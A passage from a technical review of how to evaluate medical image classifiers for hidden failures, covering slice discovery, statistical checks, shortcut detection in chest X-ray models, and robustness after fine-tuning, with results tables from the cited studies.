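| "A photo of a" plus the class name | 1% | 16% |
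| ImageNet validation set | 11% | 24% |
| Domino's descriptions | 7–9% | 20–25% |
| AdaVision's descriptions | 28% | 57% |

They conclude that Domino's groups are hardly harder than ordinary images. This is true when the comparison is with ImageNet images, but ViT-H/14 still failed several times as often on Domino's groups as on plain photographs of the same objects. Domino also had to form five groups from only five or six errors per class, because ImageNet has just 50 validation images per class and the failure rate was 11%. A third of the descriptions from one captioning method, and 62% from the other, were nonsensical or left out the object.

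AdaVision's descriptions also helped fix the model's failures. After Gao and colleagues fine-tuned ViT-H/14 on 600 images that fit the descriptions, its accuracy on other such images rose from 73% to 91%, while its ImageNet accuracy stayed at 88%. But they warn that a web collection may not suit medical images, in which case a hospital would have to search its own archive.

### Newer methods that use language

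Several recent methods start from words instead of clusters. *HiBug2* (2025) uses a GPT model to propose attributes and tag each image, then searches for combinations of tags with high error rates. For models that locate and outline objects, *GH-ESD* (2025) uses a language model to propose reasons for failure, a vision-language model to find matching cases, and a statistical test to check each proposed reason. *LADDER* (2024) looks for sentences that separate the images a model gets wrong from those it gets right, and reports its clearest gains on medical images.

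These tools can mislabel images, but random mistakes mostly make a difference between two groups look smaller, as *SPELUNKA* (Parent, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) shows for automatic captions. If a captioner mentions a pacemaker in 70% of the images that have one and 10% of those that don't, a true difference of 20 points will appear as (0.7 − 0.1) × 20 = 12 points. This assumes that the captioner is equally reliable in both groups, which may be false if one group consists of blurred images.

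In *CB-SLICE*, Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026) object that a description from a separate model may have nothing to do with why the classifier failed. Their method works on concept bottleneck models, which first predict named concepts, such as a bird's size, and then use only those concepts to predict the class. CB-SLICE groups the misclassified images by their concept predictions. In one group, which showed land birds against lakes, the model mistook them for water birds after wrongly predicting "medium size". Medium-sized birds in that dataset are water birds 94% of the time. The lake background alone could not explain the errors, because the model classified most land birds on water correctly.

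The table compares precision-at-10 for four methods on the same type of concept bottleneck model. K-means clusters embeddings without using the errors.

| Dataset | K-means | Domino | HiBug2 | CB-SLICE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds (birds on unusual backgrounds) | 0.09 | 0.62 | 0.25 | 0.83 |
| CelebA (faces) | 0.12 | 0.64 | 0.40 | 0.84 |
| MetaShift (cats outdoors, dogs indoors) | 0.15 | 0.86 | 0.50 | 0.91 |
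| MNIST-Sum (pairs of digits) | 0.08 | 0.41 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

CB-SLICE performs best in every comparison, but its concept labels gave it an advantage because they included the backgrounds, hair colours and other attributes that define the known slices. It could name a metal token only if someone had listed it as a concept. The hospital would also have to train a separate concept bottleneck model, whose errors may differ from those of its pneumonia model.

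Radiology reports are a more practical source of words for a hospital. Liu, Bhatia and Fetit (2026), in *A multimodal slice discovery framework for systematic failure detection and explanation*, extended Domino to use reports and metadata along with chest X-rays. They deliberately trained classifiers to each have one of three faults, then compared the mix of images in the discovered slices with the mix among all the errors.

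| Planted fault | All errors, unsorted | Images only | Images and metadata | Reports and metadata |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tubes and other devices correlated with the label | 0.47 | 0.57 | 0.64 | 0.55 |
| Few side-view X-rays of enlarged hearts | 0.30 | 0.62 | 0.76 | 0.85 |
| Wrong labels on front-view X-rays | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.69 | 0.74 |

Slice discovery clearly helped with the rare side views, but the metadata already recorded the view, so grouping the images by view would have found the fault too. Discovery helped little with the wrong labels. Its scores also overstate how well it would work in practice, because Liu and colleagues formed up to five slices and reported whichever best matched the planted fault, while the hospital would not know which slice that was.

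Bissoto and colleagues looked for natural failures instead. A simplified discovery method divided their X-rays into 15 groups, and the model's accuracy ranged from 61% to 92% across them. Its sensitivity ranged from 10% to 98%, compared with 39% to 60% across the metadata slices. The group with the lowest accuracy had a sensitivity of 98% and a specificity of 2%. The method used the model's predictions to form the groups, and the model flagged nearly every X-ray in this one. Any group of flagged images will have high sensitivity and low specificity, so this result is less informative than it looks.

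Two other groups consisted largely of X-rays showing support devices. The model flagged few images in either, but its sensitivity was 39% in one and 15% in the other. Nothing in the metadata explained the difference, so a radiologist would have to look at the images to work out what those in each group have in common.

### Whether people draw the right conclusions

*Where Does My Model Underperform?* (Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues, 2023) tested whether slice discovery helps people understand a model's failures. The researchers showed 15 computer science students groups of 20 photographs chosen by Domino, by another discovery method called PlaneSpot, or at random from the model's errors. The students described where they thought the model failed, producing 180 hypotheses. The researchers looked for photographs that fitted each description, and counted a hypothesis as correct if the model's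 accuracy on them was at least 20 points below its accuracy for that type of object.

Of the 136 hypotheses with enough matching photographs, 73% of those made with Domino were correct, compared with 49% for PlaneSpot and 35% for random errors. Only Domino's advantage over random errors was statistically significant. So discovery can help, but about a quarter of the hypotheses made with Domino were still wrong.

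The wrong conclusions were hard to recognise, because a hypothesis that fitted most of the 20 photographs was no more likely to be correct than one that fitted few. Johnson and colleagues suggest that the algorithms select the failures within a group and leave out similar images that the model gets right. For example, if a slice shows 15 missed pneumonias in patients with pacemakers, the staff may blame pacemakers even if the model catches most other pneumonias in such patients. Three students saw each slice, and all three gave equivalent descriptions for only 25% of the slices from the two discovery methods.

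The students described everyday objects, and radiologists might do better on X-rays. But the study still gives a reason to doubt precision-at-10, which measures whether a slice resembles a known failure, not whether people would describe it correctly. Gao and colleagues cite the study as evidence that automatic methods can overfit to a few errors. Their tool counters this by letting users test and revise a description. Konforti and colleagues and Liu and colleagues still relied mainly on precision-at-10 in 2026.

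### Separating real failures from chance

Suppose a model is right 90% of the time on every kind of image, and the staff check 100 separate slices of 50 images each. Each slice has a 2.5% chance of containing ten or more errors, which is an accuracy of 80% or less. On average, two or three of the 100 slices will therefore look this bad by chance, and there is a 92% chance that at least one will.

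The staff could demand stronger evidence by using the Bonferroni correction, which divides the acceptable risk of a false alarm by the number of slices. To keep the overall risk at 5%, they would act only on slices with at least 14 errors. But a slice with a true accuracy of 75% has at least that many errors only 36% of the time, so they would miss most such slices.

Testing a shortlist on fresh images works better. If the staff pick the five most suspicious slices and label 50 new images for each (250 in total), they can flag any slice with at least 11 errors and keep the overall risk of a false alarm below 5%. A slice with a true accuracy of 75% would be flagged 74% of the time.

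Slices from a discovery algorithm always need to be tested on fresh images, because the algorithm uses the model's errors to form them. At the extreme, it could put every error into one slice with an accuracy of 0%. The Bonferroni correction cannot fix this, because nobody knows how many possible groups the algorithm has in effect compared.

Even a real effect usually looks larger than it is when first found. Parent and colleagues looked for unexpected associations in image-text models, such as whether a search for "person" favours smiling faces. When they repeated the analysis on a second collection of faces, 14 of 15 associations kept their direction, but most became weaker. In one CLIP model, the preference for people in shirts fell from 6.1 percentage points to 0.4. Differences between the collections may explain part of the weakening.

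The hospital therefore searches for slices only in its tuning set, not in the locked test set. For each shortlisted description, the staff draw new X-rays at random from all those in the archive that fit it, without looking at the model's answers. Two radiologists label them as before, and the staff use only the new results to estimate how badly the model does. If the model fails again on patients with pacemakers, they know the problem is real, but they would need a different kind of test to show that the pacemaker causes it.

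## Checking whether the model relies on the intended evidence

A model can pass a labelled test on the second hospital's own X-rays and still use evidence that the staff would reject. Hospitals often use portable machines for patients who are too ill to stand, and those patients are more likely to have pneumonia. A model that relies partly on recognising portable X-rays will therefore score well at any hospital that works this way. The score is accurate for that hospital, but it would fall if the hospital started using portable machines for everyone. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) found that cues such as the patient's position can carry over from one collection of X-rays to another, and they warn that part of a model's accuracy on outside data may still come from shortcuts.

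### A pneumonia model that recognised hospitals

*Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) describes the pneumonia classifier that learned to recognise hospitals. The team collected 158,323 frontal chest X-rays from three American hospital systems. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the X-rays from Mount Sinai, 1.2% of those from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and 1.0% of those from Indiana. The team fine-tuned a network pretrained on ImageNet using X-rays from Mount Sinai and the NIH together. The network's AUC was 0.931 on new patients from those two systems and 0.815 on patients from Indiana.

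The pooled AUC of 0.931 was misleading even without the Indiana result. The same model had an AUC of 0.805 on Mount Sinai's X-rays alone and 0.733 on the NIH's alone. The pooled figure can exceed both because about 91% of the X-rays with pneumonia came from Mount Sinai and 80% of those without it came from the NIH. In a random pair of one X-ray with pneumonia and one without, there is a 73% chance that the first is from Mount Sinai and the second from the NIH. A model that used only the hospital to make its predictions would rank all those pairs correctly. It would give both X-rays the same score in another 25% of pairs, which count as half correct, so its AUC would be about 0.86. Zech and colleagues tested such a model, which did not use the images, and measured an AUC of 0.861.

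The team trained a network to tell the hospitals apart, and it correctly identified the source of over 99.9% of the X-rays from each of the two hospital systems. They then computed the network's prediction separately for each of 49 regions of the image. The markers that label the patient's left or right side influenced the prediction especially strongly, but many other regions also indicated the correct hospital, so covering the markers would not have hidden where an X-ray came from.

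To test whether the difference in prevalence led the pneumonia model to use this information, Zech and colleagues built training sets of 20,000 patients, half from each system, with pneumonia in 5% of patients overall. When both systems had the same rate, the model did about as well in Indiana as on new patients from the training hospitals. When one system had roughly ten times the rate of the other, the model's score rose at the training hospitals but not in Indiana. The training sets were designed to differ only in how pneumonia was divided between the hospitals, so this is good evidence that the imbalance caused the shortcut.

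Indiana had only 39 X-rays with pneumonia, so the confidence interval for the AUC of 0.815 is wide, from 0.745 to 0.885. Models trained on a single hospital system showed no clear drop there, but with so few cases a moderate drop could easily be missed. Developers still have reason to compute scores within each hospital, because adding data from a second hospital can raise the pooled score while making the model worse at its task.

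### Shortcuts that come with the encoder

In that study, the shortcut came from the labelled data. An encoder may also favour certain cues before anyone adapts it. *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning* (Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues, 2024) reports this in several models trained without class labels. Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its questioner's body language.

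One of the models was PubMedCLIP, a version of CLIP fine-tuned on radiology images and their captions. The team trained a classifier on its embeddings to detect COVID-19, using X-rays from the NIH and from a public collection on GitHub. The classifier's accuracy, averaged over the two classes, was 88.6%. It classified every NIH X-ray correctly, but on the GitHub images its accuracy was 75.2%, and it wrongly reported COVID-19 in 40% of the negative cases. There were only 25 negative cases, so the 40% is imprecise.

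To see why, the team used a method called BiLRP to examine which parts of two images make their embeddings similar. The similarity of embeddings z and z′ is the sum of the products zₖz′ₖ. BiLRP traces each zₖ back through the network to patches of the first image and each z′ₖ to patches of the second. It then multiplies the two sets of contributions and adds up the products over k, which gives a score for every pair of patches. For pairs of COVID-19 X-rays, the high-scoring patches contained written annotations. This analysis doesn't require diagnoses or a trained classifier, so a developer could run it before choosing an encoder.

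The team found a similar reliance on text in the original CLIP. A classifier trained on its embeddings to sort trucks into eight types was right 85.0% of the time. When the team added a logo to every image, accuracy fell to 80.5%. Removing the internal features that responded most strongly to text brought accuracy on the altered images back to 85.0%, which is evidence that those features had caused the drop. Two encoders trained on images alone, SimCLR and Barlow Twins, were hardly affected by the logo. But they lost 3.6 and 7.5 points on a fish classification task when the team kept only photographs containing people and rebalanced the classes, compared with 2.0 points for a network trained with labels.

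Kauffmann and colleagues trace these differences to the training methods. Text in an image helps CLIP match the image to its caption, while a person in the middle of a photograph helps the other two models recognise different crops of it. All these encoders used the older ResNet-50 architecture, so the effects may differ in size in SigLIP 2 and DINOv3, although both still learn from captions or crops.

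### Changing one thing in the image

The most direct way to test whether a model uses a cue is to change only that cue in the image and see whether the answer changes. DeGrave and colleagues trained COVID-19 classifiers on positive X-rays from one source and negative X-rays from another. The classifiers lost half of their predictive performance on X-rays from new hospitals. The team then swapped the left-right markers between positive and negative X-rays. A marker in the style common among positive X-rays raised the predicted odds of COVID-19, and the other style lowered them.

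An edit can also change a model's output just because it makes the image look strange. To check for this, DeGrave and colleagues swapped randomly chosen patches of the same size and found that this had a significantly smaller effect than swapping the markers.

The second hospital can test its pneumonia model in the same way. Suppose the staff paint over the corner marker on 500 X-rays, and the flag changes on 20 of them, or 4%. This exceeds the 3% limit in their invariance criterion. As a control, they paint over an equally large patch in an empty corner, and the flag changes on 15. The totals are similar, so the model may only be reacting to the paint. But if painting over the marker removes 18 flags and adds 2, while painting over the empty corner removes 8 and adds 7, the marker itself must be pushing the model towards flagging. The staff should therefore count the changes in each direction.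 Comparing the predicted probabilities before and after the edit is more sensitive, because a probability can change a lot without crossing the threshold for a flag.

The dependence criterion is harder to test, because removing the lungs takes a much larger edit. A model that relies on the marker might stop flagging X-rays with blacked-out lungs only because they look odd, and so pass the test. The black patches also preserve the outline of the lungs and heart, which may be informative. As a control, the staff can black out an equally large area elsewhere in the image. They can also replace the lungs with those of a healthy patient of similar build. If the model stops flagging the X-rays with healthy lungs but still flags those with the control edit, it probably depends on the lungs.

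*Core Risk Minimization using Salient ImageNet* (2022) uses random noise instead of black patches, and adds it only to the part of the image that contains a suspected shortcut. For photographs of loggerhead turtles with a telltale background, this lowered a ResNet-50's accuracy by 74 percentage points and a CLIP model's by 54. Some of this could be a reaction to noise in general, so the size of the drop is hard to interpret without a control that adds noise to another region.

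### Swapping backgrounds

The background is the most studied shortcut in everyday photographs. One standard test, Waterbirds, pastes cut-out photographs of birds onto scenes of water or land. *Perceptual Grouping in Contrastive Vision-Language Models* (2022) reports that CLIP recognised 88.3% of waterbirds on water but 70.1% on land. For land birds, its accuracy was 99.1% on land and 90.5% on water. Every image is a collage, so the pasting can't explain these differences.

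CounterAnimal uses real photographs instead. To build it, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features*, collected animal photographs from the website iNaturalist and labelled the backgrounds by hand. For each animal, they found the backgrounds on which one CLIP model was most and least accurate, and they kept the animals for which the two accuracies differed by more than 5 percentage points. This produced 7,174 photographs with "easy" backgrounds and 5,926 with "hard" ones, covering 45 animals. The model recognised 98% of polar bears on snow and 71% of those on grass.

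The table shows results for some of the 21 CLIP models they tested, which had to pick the right name out of 1,000.

| CLIP model and pretraining data | Easy | Hard | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32, LAION400M (used to select the photographs) | 67.1% | 37.0% | 30.2 |
| ViT-B/32, OpenAI | 69.1% | 45.6% | 23.5 |
| ViT-B/16, LAION2B | 73.2% | 53.2% | 20.0 |
| ViT-L/14, OpenAI | 85.4% | 70.3% | 15.1 |
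| ViT-bigG/14, LAION2B | 87.6% | 77.0% | 10.6 |
| ViT-L/14, DataComp1B | 89.3% | 79.9% | 9.4 |

Every model did worse on the hard photographs. Larger models and those trained on more carefully filtered data lost less accuracy, but training on more data did not reliably help. Models trained on ImageNet lost less accuracy than CLIP models, which Wang and colleagues take as evidence that CLIP has its own shortcuts. However, they chose the photographs because a CLIP model failed on them, so one would expect the set to be harder for CLIP models than for others.

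The background also probably doesn't cause most of the drop. The two groups contain different animals in different poses, and the selection would have picked up any difference that made the CLIP model fail. *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (2025) tested the models with a method that separates the object from its background before classifying it. The gaps for two strong CLIP models, about 10 and 6 points, hardly changed.

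In *Concept Regions Matter*, Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi (2025) sorted one CLIP model's errors by whether its answer relied mostly on the animal or mostly on the background. The model misclassified 32.1% of the easy photographs and 46.6% of the hard ones. The background was responsible for 6.2% of the easy-group errors and 7.3% of the hard-group errors. That is 2.0 and 3.4 errors per 100 photographs, so reliance on the background would explain only about 1.4 points of the 14.5-point gap. In most of the errors, the model confused similar animals, such as a jaguar and a cheetah.

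This probably understates the effect of the background. A model might need the animal to narrow the answer down to a big cat, then use the grass to choose the cheetah. Most of the evidence for "cheetah" would still lie on the animal, so the method would count the error as unrelated to the background. The same team also built a test by using an image generator to place objects from 33 classes in 20 kinds of scene. Accuracy was on average 24 points lower than on the original photographs, though some classes lost almost nothing and others lost more than 50 points. Part of the drop may come from flaws in the generated images, which the team could have controlled for by also generating a new version of each object's usual background.

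CounterAnimal therefore shows that CLIP models have predictable weaknesses, but the size of the drop doesn't measure how much they rely on backgrounds. The second hospital would have the same problem if it compared X-rays with and without a marker, because the patients in the two groups might differ in other ways.

### Generating new images

Image generators can make changes that would be difficult to paint by hand. In a generative adversarial network (GAN), one network produces images and another learns to distinguish them from real ones. DeGrave and colleagues trained GANs to make COVID-19-negative X-rays look positive and positive ones look negative. The resulting counterfactual images show how the same X-ray might have looked if it had come from the other group. The GANs changed the haziness of the lungs, as a radiologist would expect, but they also added or removed markers and altered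 the brightness of the image borders.

The classifiers reliably gave the altered X-rays the opposite label, so the GAN must have changed most of the features the classifiers used. But a GAN changes everything that differs between the groups at once, so the altered X-rays alone could not show whether the lungs or the markers mattered more. The team needed the marker swaps to separate their effects.

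NHS England's *The RISE Tool* describes a simpler use of generated images, intended for testers without a background in data science. The testers list situations that might cause trouble. A language model then adds more situations and writes a description for each image. An image generator produces the images, and the classifier labels them. The tool then plots the classifier's internal representation of each image in two dimensions so that testers can look for clusters of mistakes.

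For the trial, the team used a classifier that sorted pictures of animal faces into cats, dogs and wildlife. It had made only three errors on 1,467 ordinary test images. The trial used 288 generated images, and five testers reported on the tool. They found several likely weaknesses. For example, the classifier labelled a cat with a tennis ball as a dog, and it also labelled some pictures without any animal as dogs.

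To tell whether the ball caused the model to misclassify the cat, one would need to test the same picture without the ball. One tester asked for nearly identical images with one feature changed. NHS England chose animal images partly because nobody on the project could judge whether generated medical images were realistic. The second hospital would need radiologists to check that a generated X-ray "with a pacemaker" looks like one its machines could have taken, and that the generator has not also changed the lungs.

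### Removing the image

Some hospitals may use a vision-language model, which receives an X-ray and a written question and answers in words. Such a model can often guess the answer from the text alone. If the text includes a referral note that mentions fever, a cough and low oxygen, pneumonia is a likely answer even without the X-ray.

The simplest test is to ask the same questions without the X-rays. Suppose a model is right in 84% of cases with the X-rays and 79% without them, a difference of only 5 points. At the second hospital, a model that always answered "no pneumonia" would be right 70% of the time, so most of this model's advantage over a constant answer comes from the notes.

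A missing or blank image may be unfamiliar to the model, so another useful test is to substitute an ordinary X-ray from a different patient. A model that uses the X-ray should change many of its answers when a healthy chest replaces one with pneumonia. If it gives the same answers and describes findings that are not in the new image, its explanations can't be trusted either.

The hospital's adapted model receives no text, but the staff can run a similar check by training a small classifier on the patient's age, the type of machine and the department, without the image. The hospital-only model that reached an AUC of 0.861 came from this kind of check. A high score means that a model could do well on this dataset by using shortcuts, though it doesn't show that the image model uses them.

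### Looking inside the model

Editing images tests only the cues someone has thought of. Inspection methods can suggest other cues to test, but they provide weaker evidence because a person has to interpret the results.

The most common method is a saliency map, which assigns each pixel or region a number for how much it contributed to the model's answer and displays the numbers as colours over the image. DeGrave and colleagues' maps highlighted the lungs in some X-rays, but also markers, arrows and the edges of the image. The team used the maps to find cues, which it then tested by editing the images.

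Different explanation methods give different maps for the same answer. Agarwal and colleagues divided an image's patches into groups with similar embeddings, stopped the encoder from attending to one group at a time, and measured how far the image's similarity to the class description fell. They blocked patches inside the encoder because replacing them with black, noise or blur can make the explanation depend on the choice of filler. To compare methods, they replaced the pixels that each map ranked highest with noise and tracked the model's accuracy, which should fall quickly if the map is good. Average accuracy was about 0.18 with their maps and 0.25 with the next best method. However, this test also uses noise as filler, so it has some of the weakness they criticise in other methods.

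Even an accurate saliency map shows only which part of an image a model relied on, not which feature of that part. If the first hospital's pneumonia X-rays were slightly sharper than its other X-rays, a model could identify pneumonia by the sharpness of the lungs, and the map would still highlight the region that the staff hoped to see.

Feature visualisation creates an image that the model scores highly for a class, without using any test data. The method in *Prototype Generation* (Tagade and Rumbelow, 2023, Leap Laboratories) starts from random pixels and adjusts them until the classifier assigns all classes roughly equal probability. It then raises the score for one class while penalising abrupt differences between neighbouring pixels. If the resulting "pneumonia" prototype had a bright token in one corner, the staff could test whether the classifier relies on that token.

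Geirhos and colleagues had criticised feature visualisations because they activate a network very differently from natural images and can be manipulated without changing the network's decisions. Tagade and Rumbelow respond to the first criticism by comparing activations in each layer of a small network, ResNet-18. They measured how closely the activations for prototypes and for individual real images matched the average for real images of the class. The mean rank correlation was 0.54 for prototypes and 0.50 for individual real images. However, they tested only 11 classes and two older networks, and realistic activations do not prove that a prototype contains everything the model uses. Tagade and Rumbelow recommend using prototypes alongside test scores.

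Concept methods try to name what a model has learned. A sparse autoencoder, for example, is a second network that learns to rewrite each embedding z as a sum of a few directions from a long list:

z ≈ c + a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + … + aₘdₘ,

where c is a constant, the d's are directions shared by all images, and most of the a's are zero for any one image. Developers look at the images with the highest value of aᵢ to guess what dᵢ stands for. If a linear classifier with weights w uses the embedding, direction i adds aᵢ(w·dᵢ) to its score. Suppose direction 12 is active mainly on X-rays with a metal token, and it adds 2 to the score of one X-ray. That multiplies the predicted odds of pneumonia by e², or about 7.4. The staff can then set a₁₂ to zero for all X-rays and count how many flags disappear, which is an intervention on the model instead of the image.

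SemanticLens, a 2025 method, makes such searches easier by placing a model's internal components in the embedding space of a second model, such as CLIP, so that developers can find them by typing a phrase. For X-rays, this only works if the second model represents medical images and terms well.

People can misname a component when they look at only a few images, for the same reasons that they misjudge slices. A component that seems to respond to tokens may respond to any small bright object, including a surgical clip. The approximation also leaves out part of the embedding, and the omitted part could contain the shortcut.

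### Shortcuts that nobody suspects

Adebayo and colleagues found in 2022 that explanations of a model's predictions may not reveal a shortcut that the user does not already suspect, especially one that is hard to see, such as a slight blur. This matters because people inspect a model mainly to find cues that nobody thought to test.

One reply is that some methods now search more systematically. Kauffmann and colleagues studied a simple detector of manufacturing defects that compares each new photograph with photographs of good products. An ordinary map of the pixels behind its decision showed that the detector mostly used the defect and some irrelevant background. The team then measured the contributions of fine and coarse detail, and found that the background contributed mainly fine-grained noise. When they switched to a smoother way of shrinking the photographs, which removes such noise,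 the share of defects the detector missed rose from 4% to 26%, even though most people would have considered the smoother images better. Slightly blurring the input restored almost all of the lost performance.

Another approach automates the first part of the search. *From What to How* (2025) flags internal components of CLIP that contribute more to a class than expected, and people then inspect them. This turned up over 220 failure cases, including misleading visual cues, text in images, and words with two meanings, such as "crane". Users don't need to suspect a particular problem in advance, but someone still has to recognise that a flagged component is a problem, and a radiologist might easily overlook one that responds to image sharpness.

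One can also look for shortcuts in the data. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* uses classifiers that each respond to a single property of an X-ray. If the sharpness classifier separates the positive from the negative X-rays in a dataset, with an AUC clearly different from 0.5, a model trained on that dataset could use sharpness as a shortcut. The test found sharpness and contrast shortcuts in COVIDx, a public COVID-19 collection, but not in three datasets curated by medical professionals. It can detect cues invisible to the eye, but someone has to specify each cue to test. The first hospital's developers could run it on their source data before adapting a model.

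None of these methods can show that a model has no shortcuts. The second hospital's staff can use them to add to the list of suspected cues, test each cue by editing images and comparing the results with a suitable control, and report which cues they tested.

### Why benchmarks for shortcuts disagree

If the hospital finds that its model relies on the marker, the developers may try a training method designed to prevent shortcuts. Researchers compare such methods on benchmarks, usually by accuracy on the group where the model does worst, such as waterbirds on land. In *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks*, Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun (2024) found that the benchmarks often give conflicting results. In published results for 22 methods, the best one on Waterbirds was the second worst on NICO++, another collection of photographs with varying backgrounds.

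They propose that a useful benchmark should meet three conditions. An ordinarily trained model should do much worse on some groups than on others, different methods should get different scores, and the benchmark should agree most with others that pose a similar problem. To measure similarity, they train one model in the ordinary way and another that gives more weight to images from small groups, which discourages it from using the shortcut. They then compute

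K = log (P_reweighted / P_ordinary),

where each P is the probability that a model assigns to the correct labels of the worst group. A K near zero means that discouraging the shortcut makes little difference, so the task must be hard for other reasons.

The table shows some of their results. The spreads are standard deviations in percentage points, and the last column measures how quickly agreement with other benchmarks falls as the difference in K grows. Higher values are better.

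| Benchmark | K | Spread between groups | Spread between methods | Agreement with similar benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA (faces) | 2.39 | 23.6 | 13.9 | 0.34 |
| CheXpert (chest X-rays) | 1.35 | 31.5 | 22.9 | 0.33 |
| Waterbirds | 1.32 | 12.7 | 5.3 | 0.41 |
| MetaShift (cats and dogs) | 0.18 | 9.8 | 3.0 | 0.15 |
| ImageNetBG (changed backgrounds) | −0.01 | 0.7 | 2.2 | 0.03 |

ImageNetBG meets none of the three conditions, so a good score on it is weak evidence that a method prevents shortcuts. Averaging over all the benchmarks would mix such results with more informative ones. Bell and colleagues instead advise developers to find the benchmark most similar to their own data and use the methods that do well on it.

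CheXpert is the natural choice for the pneumonia model because it consists of chest X-rays and shows clear differences between the methods. K alone would not have been enough to choose it, since Waterbirds has almost the same K but a different best method. Computing K for the hospital's own data would also require knowing which X-rays have the marker, so K can't help with a shortcut that nobody has found.

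## Comparing the model before and after adaptation

Fine-tuning can make a model better on images like those it trained on and worse on others. In *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*, Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022) adapted pretrained encoders to six source datasets and tested the adapted models on ten shifted ones. The table shows average accuracy.

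| Method | Source images | Shifted images |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 82.9% | 66.2% |
| Full fine-tuning | 85.1% | 59.3% |
| Linear probe, then full fine-tuning | 85.7% | 68.9% |

Full fine-tuning scored 2 points higher than a probe on source accuracy but 7 points lower on the shifted images, so a developer who compared only source accuracy would choose fine-tuning. The loss on shifted images was largest for models trained on sketches and tested on photographs, clip art and paintings, where fine-tuning reached 55.5% and the probe 79.7%.

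### How fine-tuning distorts features

An encoder needs a new classifier for a new task, and developers usually start that classifier with random weights. Its first answers are mostly wrong, and each step of fine-tuning reduces the error by changing the classifier and the encoder together. Because fine-tuning uses the source images, the encoder's embeddings change more for similar images than for very different ones. The classifier fits the new embeddings, so it works badly on the very different images, whose embeddings are closer to the old ones. Kumar and colleagues call this feature distortion.

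An example with invented numbers shows the effect. Suppose each image has two properties, x₁ and x₂, and the encoder combines them into one feature, b₁x₁ + b₂x₂, with both b₁ and b₂ starting at 1. The final layer multiplies this feature by v, which starts at 0. The correct output is 2x₁ + 2x₂, but x₂ is zero in every source image.

A probe keeps the encoder fixed and learns v = 2, which is correct for every image. Fine-tuning in very small steps raises v and b₁ together until their product is 2, at v ≈ 1.25 and b₁ ≈ 1.60, while b₂ stays at 1 because the source images produce no gradient for it. Both models fit the source images perfectly, but for a new image with x₁ = 0 and x₂ = 1, the fine-tuned model outputs 1.25 instead of 2.

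Kumar and colleagues prove a general version of this for linear encoders, then check it in real networks. On a dataset of animal photographs, fine-tuning moved the embeddings of source images by 0.0188 on average and those of shifted images by 0.0167. The difference is in the predicted direction but is only about 13%, so distortion may not be the whole explanation. Stopping training early did not solve the problem. Even when the team used labels from the shifted images to choose the learning rate and stopping point, fine-tuning averaged 61.3% on those images, compared with 67.1% for the probe.

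The theory assumes that the pretrained features are good and the shift is large. On the rebuilt test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, which closely resemble the originals, fine-tuning beat the probe. Fine-tuning could also do better when the encoder was weaker. A general encoder's features may not be good enough for X-rays, so the second hospital can't tell from the theory which method would suit it.

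### Probing first, or averaging the weights

One remedy is to train a linear probe first and start fine-tuning from that classifier instead of a random one. In the small example, v would already be 2, so the error would be zero and the encoder would not change. In the animal experiment, this method moved the embeddings about a twentieth as far as ordinary fine-tuning did, and it had the highest average accuracy on both source and shifted images.

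Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2021), in *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models*, proposed averaging the weights of the old and new models, a method they call WiSE-FT. If θ₀ holds the original weights and θ₁ the fine-tuned ones, the combined model uses

θ = (1 − α)θ₀ + αθ₁,

where α is between 0 and 1. Averaging two separately trained networks normally produces a useless model. It works here because fine-tuning starts from θ₀, and accuracy stays high along the straight line from θ₀ to θ₁.

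Fine-tuning a large CLIP model on ImageNet raised its accuracy there from 76.6% to 86.2%, but lowered its average accuracy on five shifted test sets from 73.4% to 68.6%. Averaging the two models with α = 0.5 gave 86.8% and 76.9%, better than either model on both measures. Wortsman and colleagues also found that two learning rates could produce ImageNet accuracies only 0.3 points apart but accuracies under shift as much as 8 points apart, so source accuracy is a poor guide for choosing training settings.

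*The Geometry of Robustness* (2026) repeats the comparison with a smaller CLIP model and gives results for each test set. The last column shows accuracy on ImageNet-A, a set of photographs that an older network misclassified.

| Model | ImageNet | Rebuilt ImageNet test | Sketches | Artistic renditions | ImageNet-A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 68.4% | 61.9% | 48.3% | 77.6% | 50.1% |
| Fine-tuned | 81.3% | 70.6% | 45.1% | 65.6% | 36.6% |
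| Averaged weights | 82.5% | 73.1% | 51.6% | 75.1% | 47.6% |

Fine-tuning helped on the images most like the training data and hurt on the rest. Averaging recovered most of the lost performance, though the averaged model was still slightly worse than the zero-shot model on renditions and ImageNet-A.

WiSE-FT needs an original model that can already do the task to some extent, and zero-shot CLIP cannot for some medical images. *Benchmarking Low-Shot Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts* (2023) reports that its accuracy on the lymph node images of Camelyon17 was about 50%, which is chance level for a yes-or-no task. For encoders without a text classifier, the same paper averages a linear probe with the model fine-tuned from that probe, and the developers of the pneumonia model could do the same. Because they used LoRA, they can average the encoder by scaling the correction BA by α, since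 (1 − α)W + α(W + BA) = W + αBA. They should choose α on labelled tuning images, including some from the target hospital if possible.

### What happens with current encoders

The classic results come from CLIP and older networks. Hwang, Cheung and colleagues (2024) also tested newer encoders, including SigLIP 2, in *Large Pretraining Datasets Don't Guarantee Robustness after Fine-Tuning in Image Classification*. Their benchmark, ImageNet-RIB, uses eight variants of ImageNet, such as sketches, cartoons and corrupted photographs. They fine-tuned a model on one variant, measured how its accuracy changed on the other seven, and repeated this with each variant as the training set.

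The table shows the average change in percentage points. Elastic weight consolidation is a training method that penalises changes to the weights that mattered most in the original model.

| Encoder | Accuracy before | Full fine-tuning | LoRA | Averaged weights | Elastic weight consolidation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/32, LAION-100M | 38.6% | −7.3 | −35.2 | +1.7 | −1.5 |
| CLIP ViT-B/16, LAION-2B | 53.5% | −37.4 | −52.5 | −23.2 | −13.1 |
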